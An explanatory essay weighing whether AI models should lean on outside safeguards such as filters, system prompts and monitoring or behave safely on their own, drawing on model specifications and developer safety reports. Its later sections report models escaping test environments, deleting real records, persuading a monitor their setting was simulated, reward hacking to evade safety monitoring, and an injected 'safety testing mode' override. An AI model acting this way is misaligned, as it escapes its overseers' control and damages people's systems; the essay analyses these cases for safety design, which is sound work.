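# Should an AI model count on outside safeguards or behave as if it stands alone?

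## The model, the safeguards around it, and the choice to be made

Companies that offer AI language models rarely rely on the model alone for safety. The model usually runs inside a larger system in which programs screen requests, written instructions set the limits of a product, and staff or software look for abuse afterwards. Training also gives the model habits of its own, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb. Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide the safety work between the model and the system around it, and in particular whether the model should be less cautious because other protections are probably there.

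The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that builds a product or service on the model, such as a hospital building a reference tool for its wards. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, uses "developer" for the customer who builds the application, whom this report calls a deployer. *Model-level safety* is safe behaviour that comes from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An *external safeguard* is any protection outside the weights.

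### One request on its way through the system

Suppose someone asks an AI model for the maximum safe dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). This is an ordinary medical question, and the answer is on the packet. Parents, nurses and people with persistent headaches ask it. A few people ask because they are thinking of taking too much, which can destroy the liver, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them from everyone else.

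The system checks the account before the question reaches the model. The deployer may ask its users to log in, give their age or provide a professional registration. The developer knows which deployer is paying for access and can revoke that access.

Next the system adds a *system prompt*, the instructions that a deployer or developer places before the user's conversation. OpenAI writes its own "system" messages and its customers write "developer" messages, but customers may not know that the system messages exist. Anthropic opens every conversation in its own Claude apps with a system prompt, according to its documentation page *System prompts*. Some safety guidance is included in these prompts. A summary on the software-news aggregator daily.dev lists a much longer section on child safety and new guidance on disordered eating among the April 2026 changes to the Claude app's prompt. A system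 prompt is a safeguard outside the model's weights, but it has no effect unless the model follows it.

A *filter*, or classifier, is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and can block or reroute them whether or not the main model cooperates. An input filter would probably let the paracetamol question through, or it might send the conversation to a version of the product that shows a crisis line. The model then reads the system prompt and the question as one stretch of text and writes an answer, which an output filter can check before the user sees it. Output filters are built to detect particular problems, so one that looks for encouragement of self-harm might miss a misplaced decimal point in a dose.

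Monitoring is the last safeguard to act, sometimes days after the model has answered, so it can stop a pattern of abuse but can't prevent a user from reading the answer. OpenAI describes automated monitoring for breaches of its usage policies. After human review, the company may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

*Defence in depth* is an engineering term for using several protections so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) endorses the idea by name and explains that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also relies on monitoring and policy enforcement.

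Not every request passes through all of these safeguards. A deployer can bypass the developer's finished app and connect its own software to the model through a programming interface (an API), which passes text to and from the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run it on their own machines.

| Layer | Who controls it | Bare programming interface | Downloaded weights |
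|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer checks deployers; deployer checks users | Developer still knows the deployer; nobody may be checking users | Gone |
| System prompt | Developer in its own apps; mostly the deployer elsewhere | Usually empty unless the deployer writes one | Empty unless the person running the model writes one |
| Input and output filters | Developer, deployer or both | Developer's filters may remain; deployer must add its own | Gone unless the person running the model adds them |
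| The model's own training | Developer | Unchanged | Present, but anyone can modify it |
| Later monitoring | Developer and deployer | Developer may still watch traffic | Gone, apart from what the person running the model sets up |

The system prompt is easy to underrate as a safeguard. Anthropic notes that updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to the Claude API, so a deployer that builds an app for teenagers on the same model does not inherit the app prompt's guidance on disordered eating. Unless the deployer writes similar guidance, its users are protected only by the model's training and any filters that are running.

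### Belief, policy and responsibility

People who argue about whether a model should count on outside safeguards tend to mix up three questions: one of fact, one of conduct and one of who bears the burden.

A model often has little information about its surroundings. OpenAI writes that the assistant "rarely knows" the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. OpenAI also says that in applications built on the API, the assistant cannot tell whether there is an end user distinct from the deployer. The paracetamol question might come from a patient or from a programmer checking that the connection works.

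Even if a model's beliefs are accurate, they don't settle how the developer should train it to act. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the assistant should act as if the side effects of its actions will be real, even when it is probably in a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. The model may judge correctly that the files it is about to delete are dummies, but it should still treat them as real under this rule. OpenAI's reason is that tests are only useful if the model behaves consistently across training, testing and use. OpenAI kept the rule in the new version of the Spec, which it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's comparison of the old and new texts, quotes the rule as a root-level instruction, the highest level of authority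 in the Spec.

The same Spec also lets the model adjust its behavior to reliable information about its surroundings. OpenAI advises deployers to describe their tools to the model, because it should behave differently in a terminal on someone's personal computer than in a disposable test environment. "Act as if" applies when the model has no such information, and does not require it to ignore what it has been told.

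Another question is who should bear the burden of safety and answer for its failures. Filters and human reviewers cost money, while a more cautious model gives users fewer useful answers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. Under this division, preventing some misuse is not the model's job. For example, the model should answer a shopkeeper who asks how shoplifters operate. If the shopkeeper turns out to be a shoplifter, OpenAI treats that as human misuse and addresses it through its usage policies and action against the account.

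Legal duties also matter to this division, but a model can't tell from a law or contract which safeguards are actually in place. A deployer may have promised to run a filter and never switched it on. Similarly, a hospital's duty to check every dose gives the model a reason to relax only if the hospital does check. Conversely, a developer can train a model to be careful on its own and still hold the deployer to its promise.

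### Why "act as if" is about a policy

Training produces a policy, a rule that takes whatever text the model receives and returns an answer, and the same rule runs in every conversation. If two conversations contain exactly the same text, the model responds to both in the same way, apart from random variation in wording. If only one of them has a filter, and the filter leaves no trace in the text, the model cannot be less cautious in that conversation than in the other. Such a filter can affect the model's behaviour only if the developer assumed during training that it would be there, and that assumption then applies to every conversation, including those without a filter.

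Suppose a million people send the bare paracetamol question, 100 of them intend to harm themselves, and nine conversations in ten have some outside protection that would step in for those people. A model that assumes the protection exists is right 900,000 times and wrong 100,000 times. If the 100 people at risk are spread evenly, about ten of them get an answer without that protection. The figure may well be higher, because someone whom one product turns away can try another. A model that refused everyone would turn away 999,900 people who don't intend to harm themselves, even though the number they asked for is printed on the box.

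Even if a model correctly estimates a nine in ten chance that an outside filter is in place, whether it should rely on one depends on what happens in the remaining tenth of cases and what users lose if the model is cautious in all of them. If the model withholds a medicine dose that is printed on the packet, users seem to lose a lot and gain little protection. The balance would be very different for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen, even with the same chance of a filter.

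OpenAI applies this reasoning to political persuasion. In one of the 2025 Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. In the approved reply, the model offers general arguments but declines to tailor them to him. He is probably telling the truth, and tailoring the arguments might do him no harm. But the reply has to suit everyone who could send the same message, and if the model complied, anyone could get around the rule against targeted manipulation by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

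### Two ways to go wrong

A model can contribute to harm when someone misuses its answer or when the answer is wrong. OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages among the errors it wants to reduce. A model can also over-refuse, which means declining or weakening an answer to a legitimate request. The 2025 Spec marks several refusals as violations, including refusals to explain legal insider trading and to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who has shown no intention of building one.

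An external filter can block a harmful answer, but it cannot supply a useful one that the model withheld. Developers who run good filters therefore have a reason to let the model be more forthcoming. Where there are no filters, the model's harmful answers go straight to the user.

A model shows *safeguard-reliant behaviour* when it is less cautious because it assumes other protections are present. *Stand-alone behaviour* is chosen to be acceptable even if no other protection exists. The paracetamol question shows how much the two differ in practice, and the difference depends a good deal on the setting.

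According to the hospital tool's system prompt, the users are ward staff and a pharmacist reviews every order. A safeguard-reliant model might give only the standard adult maximum dose and rely on the pharmacist to notice if the patient weighs 40 kilograms or has liver disease. A stand-alone model would also answer, and in clinical language, since the prompt is decent evidence of who is asking. But it would state which patients the dose applies to and ask about weight and liver function, because its answer has to be safe even if nobody reviews the order.

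The prompt for the teenagers' app gives the users' ages and mentions moderators who watch for signs of self-harm. A safeguard-reliant model might repeat the paracetamol limit on the packet and leave any worry about the user to the moderators. A stand-alone model might give the same limit for the user's age, warn that cold remedies often contain the same drug, and suggest checking with a parent or pharmacist. If earlier messages sounded desperate, it would respond to that first. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user says they have lost their job, can't pay the rent, and want to know where to buy a rope. The approved reply offers support and doesn't say where to buy one. A badly trained stand-alone model might refuse every teenager who asks about paracetamol, including one who has a fever and is home alone.

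Without a system prompt, the model has only the question to go on. A safeguard-reliant model might infer from this that it is talking to a programmer, or that the developer's filters are running, and answer without caveats. A stand-alone model would look for an answer that helps the nurse and the parent and does little harm if the reader is in trouble. It would give the usual adult limit, say who should take less, and advise anyone who has taken too much to get medical help at once, even if they feel well.

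The stand-alone model answers the question in all three settings. It differs from the safeguard-reliant model mostly in taking more care over things that somebody else might have caught, which adds a sentence or two to the answer to a low-stakes question. This care has a greater downside when no extra sentence would make the answer safe and the model must either help or decline. People hold three main positions on those requests.

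- The model may count on the safeguards around it, because the developer can design the system as a whole and let other layers catch what a more helpful model lets through.
- The model should behave well with nothing around it, because it often cannot tell which protections are present and its answers should be acceptable if there are none.
- The model should keep a small set of fixed limits everywhere and let credible information about the setting decide the rest.

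## First position: the model may count on the safeguards around it

Many harmful uses of an AI model look harmless from inside the conversation. A scammer who wants a phishing email can ask for a polite note about an urgent deadline, then add a malicious link or attachment. People who would let the model count on outside safeguards argue that, because the model can't see what makes such a request harmful, some other part of the system has to deal with it. A model that tries to do so anyway, they say, will mostly turn away honest users.

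The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They wrote mainly about misuse, but they think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and biased answers.

### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email is just a regular email. The harm is in the web page or the attachment, and the scammer has no reason to show either to the model. In their small-scale tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people from public information. To refuse all such requests, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including a shop's sale announcement.

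Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples work the same way. Someone trying to make a bioweapon would mostly ask about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards, without needing the model to write anything false. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

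A more capable model would not necessarily solve this, because the attacker decides what the model reads. Capability does help when all the pieces arrive in one conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had put together. A real propagandist could have opened a new conversation for each part.

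Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's history, which is easier than judging a single request because the account may have sent hundreds, and an analyst may be able to match them to a later attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

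They would also change red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They think someone can always misuse a model, so testers should find out what new things it lets attackers do, early enough to warn the people who will have to defend against attacks. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer would rather not discover that its model is good for hacking if it has no way to prevent that.

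The essay has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to make them. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still thought a blanket refusal to generate nudes was worthwhile, because it hinders honest users far less than a refusal to write emails. They wrote that aligning models is not useless, but that safety work has to be much broader.

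Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. In 2024 it could play down the danger of bioweapons advice because the information was already on the internet and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, biology experts said Mythos 5 gave strong operational support, including help with procurement. In a separate chemical-weapons trial, PhD chemists who had the model did significantly better than those who had only the internet. The danger is greater than the essay assumed, but its point about context still holds. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement also says that a question that helps a biology researcher could be dangerous coming from someone else.

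### Safety judged in its setting

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical devices have long judged safety by where and how people will use a product. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare that tradition with how AI companies test general-purpose models. An engineer starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, works back to the faults that could cause it, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. The engineer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific application in a defined environment.

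McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which needs different protection in different places. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force and take great care over the control software. In a factory the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Car makers have a procedure for analysing a part without knowing its setting, but McDermid and colleagues found it difficult in practice. Even a flat electric motor can go on each wheel, on the rear axle or in several other arrangements, and the analysis has to cover all of them. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

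McDermid and colleagues therefore hesitate to call a model unsafe based on its test scores alone. They note that attempts to get around a model's training may succeed tens of percent of the time in tests, while safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours. They say the importance of this gap depends on how the model is used. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the extreme example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The model inside could only choose between those two labels, however clever or ill-intentioned it was.

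The comparison with engineering supports relying on outside safeguards, up to a point. Engineers can rely on a control because they designed it or at least inspected the design, but the maker of a general-purpose model usually can't see the controls in the hospital or app that will use it. Engineers also build critical components to a high standard even when they have backups, and try to ensure that no single failure can cause a hazard. If the hospital's paracetamol tool leaves every dosing error for the pharmacist to catch, a patient can get the wrong dose when one tired pharmacist misses an error.

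### Meta hands the system to the deployer

Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, takes a version of this view in its advice to deployers. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for Llama 3.1, describes Llama as "part of a broader system" that deployers design for their own purposes. Meta trained some safety into the model and offered further protections that deployers could add. On this account, whoever builds a product on Llama has to finish the safety work.

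Meta told deployers to add safeguards suited to their systems and supplied some free of charge. Llama Guard 3 is a filter that moderates content in several languages. Prompt Guard looks for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model reads in order to hijack the model. For the later Llama 4 models, Meta released Llama Guard 4, which checks both prompts and responses. It has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, so a small company could afford to run it.

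The filter's origin matters to anyone who relies on it. Meta built Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it is supposed to check, and training what remained on moderation examples, according to a description hosted by NVIDIA. McDermid and colleagues warn that when a developer adapts one underlying model to act as a control on another copy, both may share limitations and fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call a common mode failure. Llama Guard's extra training may well prevent many shared failures, but a deployer shouldn't assume that the filter and the model fail independently.

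Meta can't check whether a deployer has installed any of these safeguards. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Meta can't see a Llama model's inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded it. Meta's system-level approach is therefore advice, backed by a licence with an acceptable use policy.

Meta's stance in 2026 looks much the same. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for people to run on their own machines. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page tells deployers to test the model for their own use and "add appropriate guardrails", and Meta's developer site still lists its Llama protections alongside the Muse models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay with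 the release that puts more weight on spreading the technology widely. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes its line about "balance of power as the foundation of safety". SiliconANGLE reports that Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's board would be able to define safety criteria for its AI, so the company has not left safety entirely to deployers.

A more radical version would remove the model's own refusals and have each deployer add whatever safeguards its product needs. Meta doesn't go that far, since it trains safety into Llama, and neither do Narayanan and Kapoor. For internal testing, Anthropic makes something close to such a model, a "helpful-only" version with less of the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its testers told the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to run a fake grassroots campaign on simulated social media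 to keep a candidate's supporters from voting. It met 67.1% of the test's success criteria, while the fully trained models refused essentially from the first turn. If developers released helpful-only models, anyone could get help with such a campaign from a product whose deployer forgot to add filters.

### One set of weights, several sets of filters

A developer that controls both the model and the system around it can give the same model different safeguards for different users, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and work on building frontier AI. It released Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important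 software. It also planned a programme to give selected biology researchers the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Deployers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic says the filters are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

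This design supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say the model lacks. A request to find a way into a piece of software may read the same whether it comes from a defender or a thief. Anthropic can't tell which from the text, so it vets organisations and changes the filters for those it trusts. It also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. This is close to the retrospective monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended.

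In its account of the training process and the new safeguards, Anthropic does not say that it also trained the model to refuse less wherever a filter would catch the request. With the filters off, the model refused 90.25% of malicious requests in a coding test, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8, but any number of changes in training could have caused a drop of that size. The model still refused most of these requests, so the filters are clearly not the only thing stopping them.

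Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic relies heavily on outside safeguards but treats them as temporary fixes that don't excuse the model's own failings. Its reviewers found that Mythos 5 gave overly specific guidance on illegal drugs when users presented their questions as harm reduction. Before launch, Anthropic changed the system prompt in its Claude apps to make Fable 5 decline to give doses and drug combinations, and its behaviour improved significantly. Anthropic still calls it a priority to build the same distinction into future training. It reports a similar plan for weaknesses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the system prompt fixed some problems better than others.

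### Does the model get to do less?

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a model can't prevent all misuse, and their phishing email example is hard to refute. But this doesn't imply that the model should prevent less misuse than it can. A model that can't recognise every misuse may still be able to stop the obvious cases. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, makes the related point that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting of use.

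Before concluding that a model may be less cautious because it can't catch everything, a developer needs to know that the model's caution does real harm, that another safeguard would catch what a less cautious model lets through, and that this safeguard is actually running. The essay argues the first point well. Its discussion of nude images also shows that the harm varies, since a refusal based on poor information can be worthwhile if honest users lose little by it. Defences at the receiving end are the best examples of safeguards that a developer can expect to be running. An email provider scans incoming mail regardless of which model wrote it or what the deployer forgot to install, whereas a developer has no such assurance about a deployer's own filter.

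A filter that reads only the conversation also lacks much of the same context as the model, such as the attachment to the phishing email. Anthropic dealt with this by making Fable's filters deliberately broad, so at launch they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. This moved the over-refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to avoid from the model to the filter. It did less damage there because the user still got an answer from a capable model, but a student asking about cell membranes could be sent to the older model because of what someone else might do.

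People who favour outside safeguards reply that a developer can change a filter quickly and for one group of customers at a time. Anthropic's release supports the point about speed. The company updates filters and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and it planned to narrow the broad filters after launch. By 11 June, two days after the release, it had revised the filter for frontier AI development so that blocked requests went to an Opus model. It also promised to update its defences quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most or all tasks. Retraining a model to fix each of these problems would probably take much longer and might change its behaviour in other areas.

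But speed is a reason to have filters, and a developer can put fast filters around a cautious model. Tailoring is a better reason for the model itself to hold back less. If Anthropic had trained the model to refuse all work on software vulnerabilities, it would still refuse after Anthropic lifted the filter for a trusted defender. To serve both the defender and the general public with one model, a developer needs a model that will do the work and filters that block that work for everyone else.

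This holds only for requests that some customer ought to be able to make. Anthropic's coding test includes requests for software that monitors people without their consent. The company would not want to lift that refusal for any trusted group, so leaving the refusal to a filter adds no useful flexibility. Keeping dangerous abilities in the weights and the restraint outside them also creates a risk, because anyone who stole the weights would get the abilities without the filters. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance through such a theft.

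## Second position: the model should behave well with nothing around it

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without its filters. Ordinary mistakes can also remove safeguards, such as when a deployer forgets to switch on a filter or an engineer sets up a test machine wrongly. People who favour stand-alone behaviour want the model to behave acceptably in these cases too, because nobody knows in advance when they will happen.

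In a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic concluded that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." The assessment also described secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers of defence, so expecting a model to behave well on its own is no reason to remove outside safeguards. Airlines likewise train pilots to fly without autopilot but still install it. Anthropic's models don't yet meet this standard. In a simulated copy of one incident, two newer models still took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time.

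### Safeguards that are missing or broken

Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity filters for these tests to find out what the models could do. An outside company had built the test environment, and a set-up mistake left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. Running without filters seemed safe because the environment was supposed to be closed. A developer that makes its model less careful because filters exist is likewise weakening one safeguard on the assumption that another will work.

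Safeguards can also be missing by accident inside the company that built them. Anthropic is adding controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) under weaker protections than it intends. If the developer needs technical controls to ensure that the intended protections are in place, a model can hardly confirm this from reading a prompt.

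The incidents are at least as good an argument for fixing the safeguards as for improving the model. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since built a filter that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

But some safeguards work only if the model behaves reasonably well. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed the most worrying incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and this persuaded the monitor as well. The company's new live monitors did reliably catch such behaviour, so not all monitoring has this weakness. Still, the incident means a developer can't always treat the model's judgement and the check on it as separate protections.

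### Claims that a safeguard exists

A model learns about many of its safeguards from text, and anyone who can add text to the conversation can invent one. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a message at the system level, which OpenAI reserves for itself, tells the model that it is in a special "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. The user then asks for a sexual story about a high-school student, and the approved reply is a refusal. OpenAI accepts that unrestricted models are very useful for safety testing, but it doesn't want a message to turn a publicly deployed model into one. Testers can use a separate model, as Anthropic's testers did with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.

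Documents can also contain false claims. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the new security procedures on their company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm, even if the page looks official.

A claim about a model's safeguards can be false without anyone lying. The prompts in Anthropic's tests stated that the model had no internet access, which was what the designers intended. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, but the statement becomes false, and a model that was relying on it no longer has a reason to hold back.

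A model that took this argument too far would ignore the hospital's statement that its users are ward staff, which is true and helps it give a better answer. The model can instead consider how much harm would follow if a claim were false, and who gains from making it. People have a reason to invent safeguards, because claiming one might get them an answer the model would otherwise withhold, but hardly anyone gains by pretending a safeguard is missing. A model can therefore accept "this service has no filter", since the only risk is being more careful than necessary. It should be more doubtful about "a moderator reads everything" when that claim comes with a dangerous request.

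### Harm that nobody can undo

Monitoring after the event is most useful when someone can still repair the damage. A developer that discovers abuse can close the account, but it can't unsend an email or restore records that had no backup. In one of the incidents Anthropic described, a model deleted a real company's records.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells the model to minimise irreversible effects in particular. Before taking an irreversible step, the model should consider backing up the current state or doing a dry run. It should also prefer actions it can easily reverse over those that would leave someone else with extra work. This is a small example of stand-alone behaviour, because the model doesn't count on a colleague to clean up after it.

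If a harm is severe enough, it can be worth having the model guard against it even behind a good filter. If a filter stops nine in ten dangerous answers and the harm from each takes an hour to repair, preventing the rest may not justify inconveniencing every user. But if the harm is a thousand times as bad, the answers that get through still do a hundred times as much damage as the less harmful ones would with no filter at all.

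But the argument from irreversibility only works for harms that are severe as well as permanent. Almost everything a model does is irreversible in a loose sense, since a user can't unread an answer or get back an evening lost to a refusal. The argument is also stronger against relying on later monitoring than against relying on filters, which act before the harm happens. Someone who wants a filter to handle questions about dangerous pathogens can accept all of this, provided the filter is running. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, it can't recall them or be sure that anyone running the model uses the filter.

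### Good behaviour that depends on a checker

The remaining argument is about a model's character, or its equivalent. A model that behaves well only because something checks its work may have learned to satisfy the checker, and may stop behaving well when the checker is gone. Anthropic points out that containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it.

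Anthropic saw a mild version of this in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from other training tasks that did mention one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that training on flawed rewards can cause serious misbehavior, but it doesn't show that ordinary models behave well only when they're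 watched.

In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. If models behaved well mainly because they thought someone was checking, they should have done better there. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the purpose it was given was right or wrong. The gaps between testing and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

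These results count against the simple view that models behave well when watched. They also raise a problem for relying on safeguards, because the agents' behaviour still depended on a belief about their surroundings that was often wrong.

Proponents of this argument also tend to confuse two different habits. A model that behaves well only under supervision gets worse when the supervision stops, while a model that relies on safeguards is less careful when they are present and should become more careful without them. None of this evidence shows that teaching a model to rely on safeguards also teaches it to behave well only under supervision.

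In both cases, however, the model's belief about its surroundings changes what it is willing to do, and its own reasoning helps produce that belief. Anthropic found that its models selectively interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing their task. If "a filter will catch it" were enough to permit an answer, a model intent on finishing its task would have a reason to believe that the filter would work. This seems a stronger argument for stand-alone behaviour than the general worry about unsupervised models, because it applies even to a model that would be more careful if it knew it was alone.

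### OpenAI's rule on side effects

OpenAI asks for one part of stand-alone behaviour in its rule about acting in simulations and tests, though only for actions. In the October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise". OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects includes buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to a system.

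The 2025 wording covered a model that was "likely operating within" a simulation. The new wording also covers a task that someone has merely called a simulation. A model following the new wording could not treat a prompt's claim that everything is simulated as permission to do damage.

OpenAI has changed the authority level of the section that used to contain the rule about simulations. In 2025 the rule was part of "Control and communicate side effects", a root-level section, so neither users nor deployers could override it. According to the change log that Mowshowitz quotes, the section is now at user level, so a user can explicitly override it. But Mowshowitz quotes the rule separately, with a root-level label, while discussing new material on human oversight. On that reading, a user can override the general guidance on side effects but not the rule about simulations.

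Even so, the root label protects less than it seems to, because the rule makes an exception for explicit instructions to treat the side effects as unreal. The exception doesn't cover guesses or descriptions. Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it told testers to write instructions instead of claims.

Mowshowitz was sorry to see the wider section demoted, and also objects that the rule mentions only side effects. If the side effects are real, the direct effects must be real too. This matters when a model is assigned to delete a database, because the deletion is then a direct effect. A sensible reading would cover both, but OpenAI could easily write "all effects".

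The rule describes intended behaviour, and models may not always follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In the hospital, the rule would matter if the model could enter medicine orders as well as answer questions. Suppose it finds an order for paracetamol under the name "Test Patient". The record is probably a dummy, but a hurried clerk may have used it for a patient who had just arrived. The model should check the dose as if a nurse were about to give it, because an unnecessary check would take only a few seconds.

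### From actions to answers

OpenAI discusses control of side effects mainly for agents, which have to fill in details as they work. An answer changes nothing until somebody reads it and decides what to do, but it can still have foreseeable results. Newsroom America reports that under the new Spec, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A model that is careless about a dose because the question looks like a test makes the same mistake as one that deletes files because they look like dummies. To that extent, the rule also applies to answers, and the model should assume that the reader is real.

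A rule against assuming a simulation doesn't require a model to behave as if it stands alone, because a real file may have a backup and a real patient may have a pharmacist. Treating a dummy file as real wastes a little time, but treating every reader as unprotected could deprive many honest people of an answer. Uncertainty about a reader is also harder to resolve, since an agent can often do a dry run first, but a stranger can lie when the model asks a question.

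Another line in OpenAI's 2025 Spec is a better guide for answers, although OpenAI wrote it about side effects. If the model can't find out which trade-off the user would prefer, it should make reasonable assumptions "while ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios". For safeguards, this means choosing a reply that would be acceptable whether or not a filter is running. The model should plan only for plausible scenarios, because it would answer very little if it planned for the worst reader it could imagine.

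### Would such a model refuse too much?

The main objection to stand-alone behaviour is that a model which thinks it is the only barrier will refuse too much. It would have some reason to, since every doubtful request would look like the last chance to prevent a disaster. On the paracetamol question, such a model might think only of the few people who could be planning an overdose and turn everyone away, leaving a parent with a feverish child to guess.

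Defenders of stand-alone behaviour reply that it means sound judgement rather than maximum caution. A model with nothing around it has nobody to correct its refusals either. If it can't count on a pharmacist to catch a wrong dose, it also can't count on one to supply the right dose after it refuses. It therefore has to consider the harm from refusing as well as the harm from answering, and should answer an ordinary question about paracetamol doses.

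OpenAI's guidance also supports this position. Under its 2025 Spec, the model should never refuse unless the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of rules and instructions, requires it. To address errors such as wrong medicine doses, OpenAI suggests avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves. However, when two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. When OpenAI announced the 2026 version, it wrote that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

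Someone might ask how much paracetamol would kill a person of their weight, and add that a crisis team is reading the chat. A model with good judgement that acts as if it stands alone would withhold the figure, ask whether they are thinking of harming themselves, and tell them how to get help immediately. A toxicology student who asked the same thing would have to look it up elsewhere, which is a small loss. The person gets a decent reply even if there is no crisis team, and the model's care does no harm if there is one.

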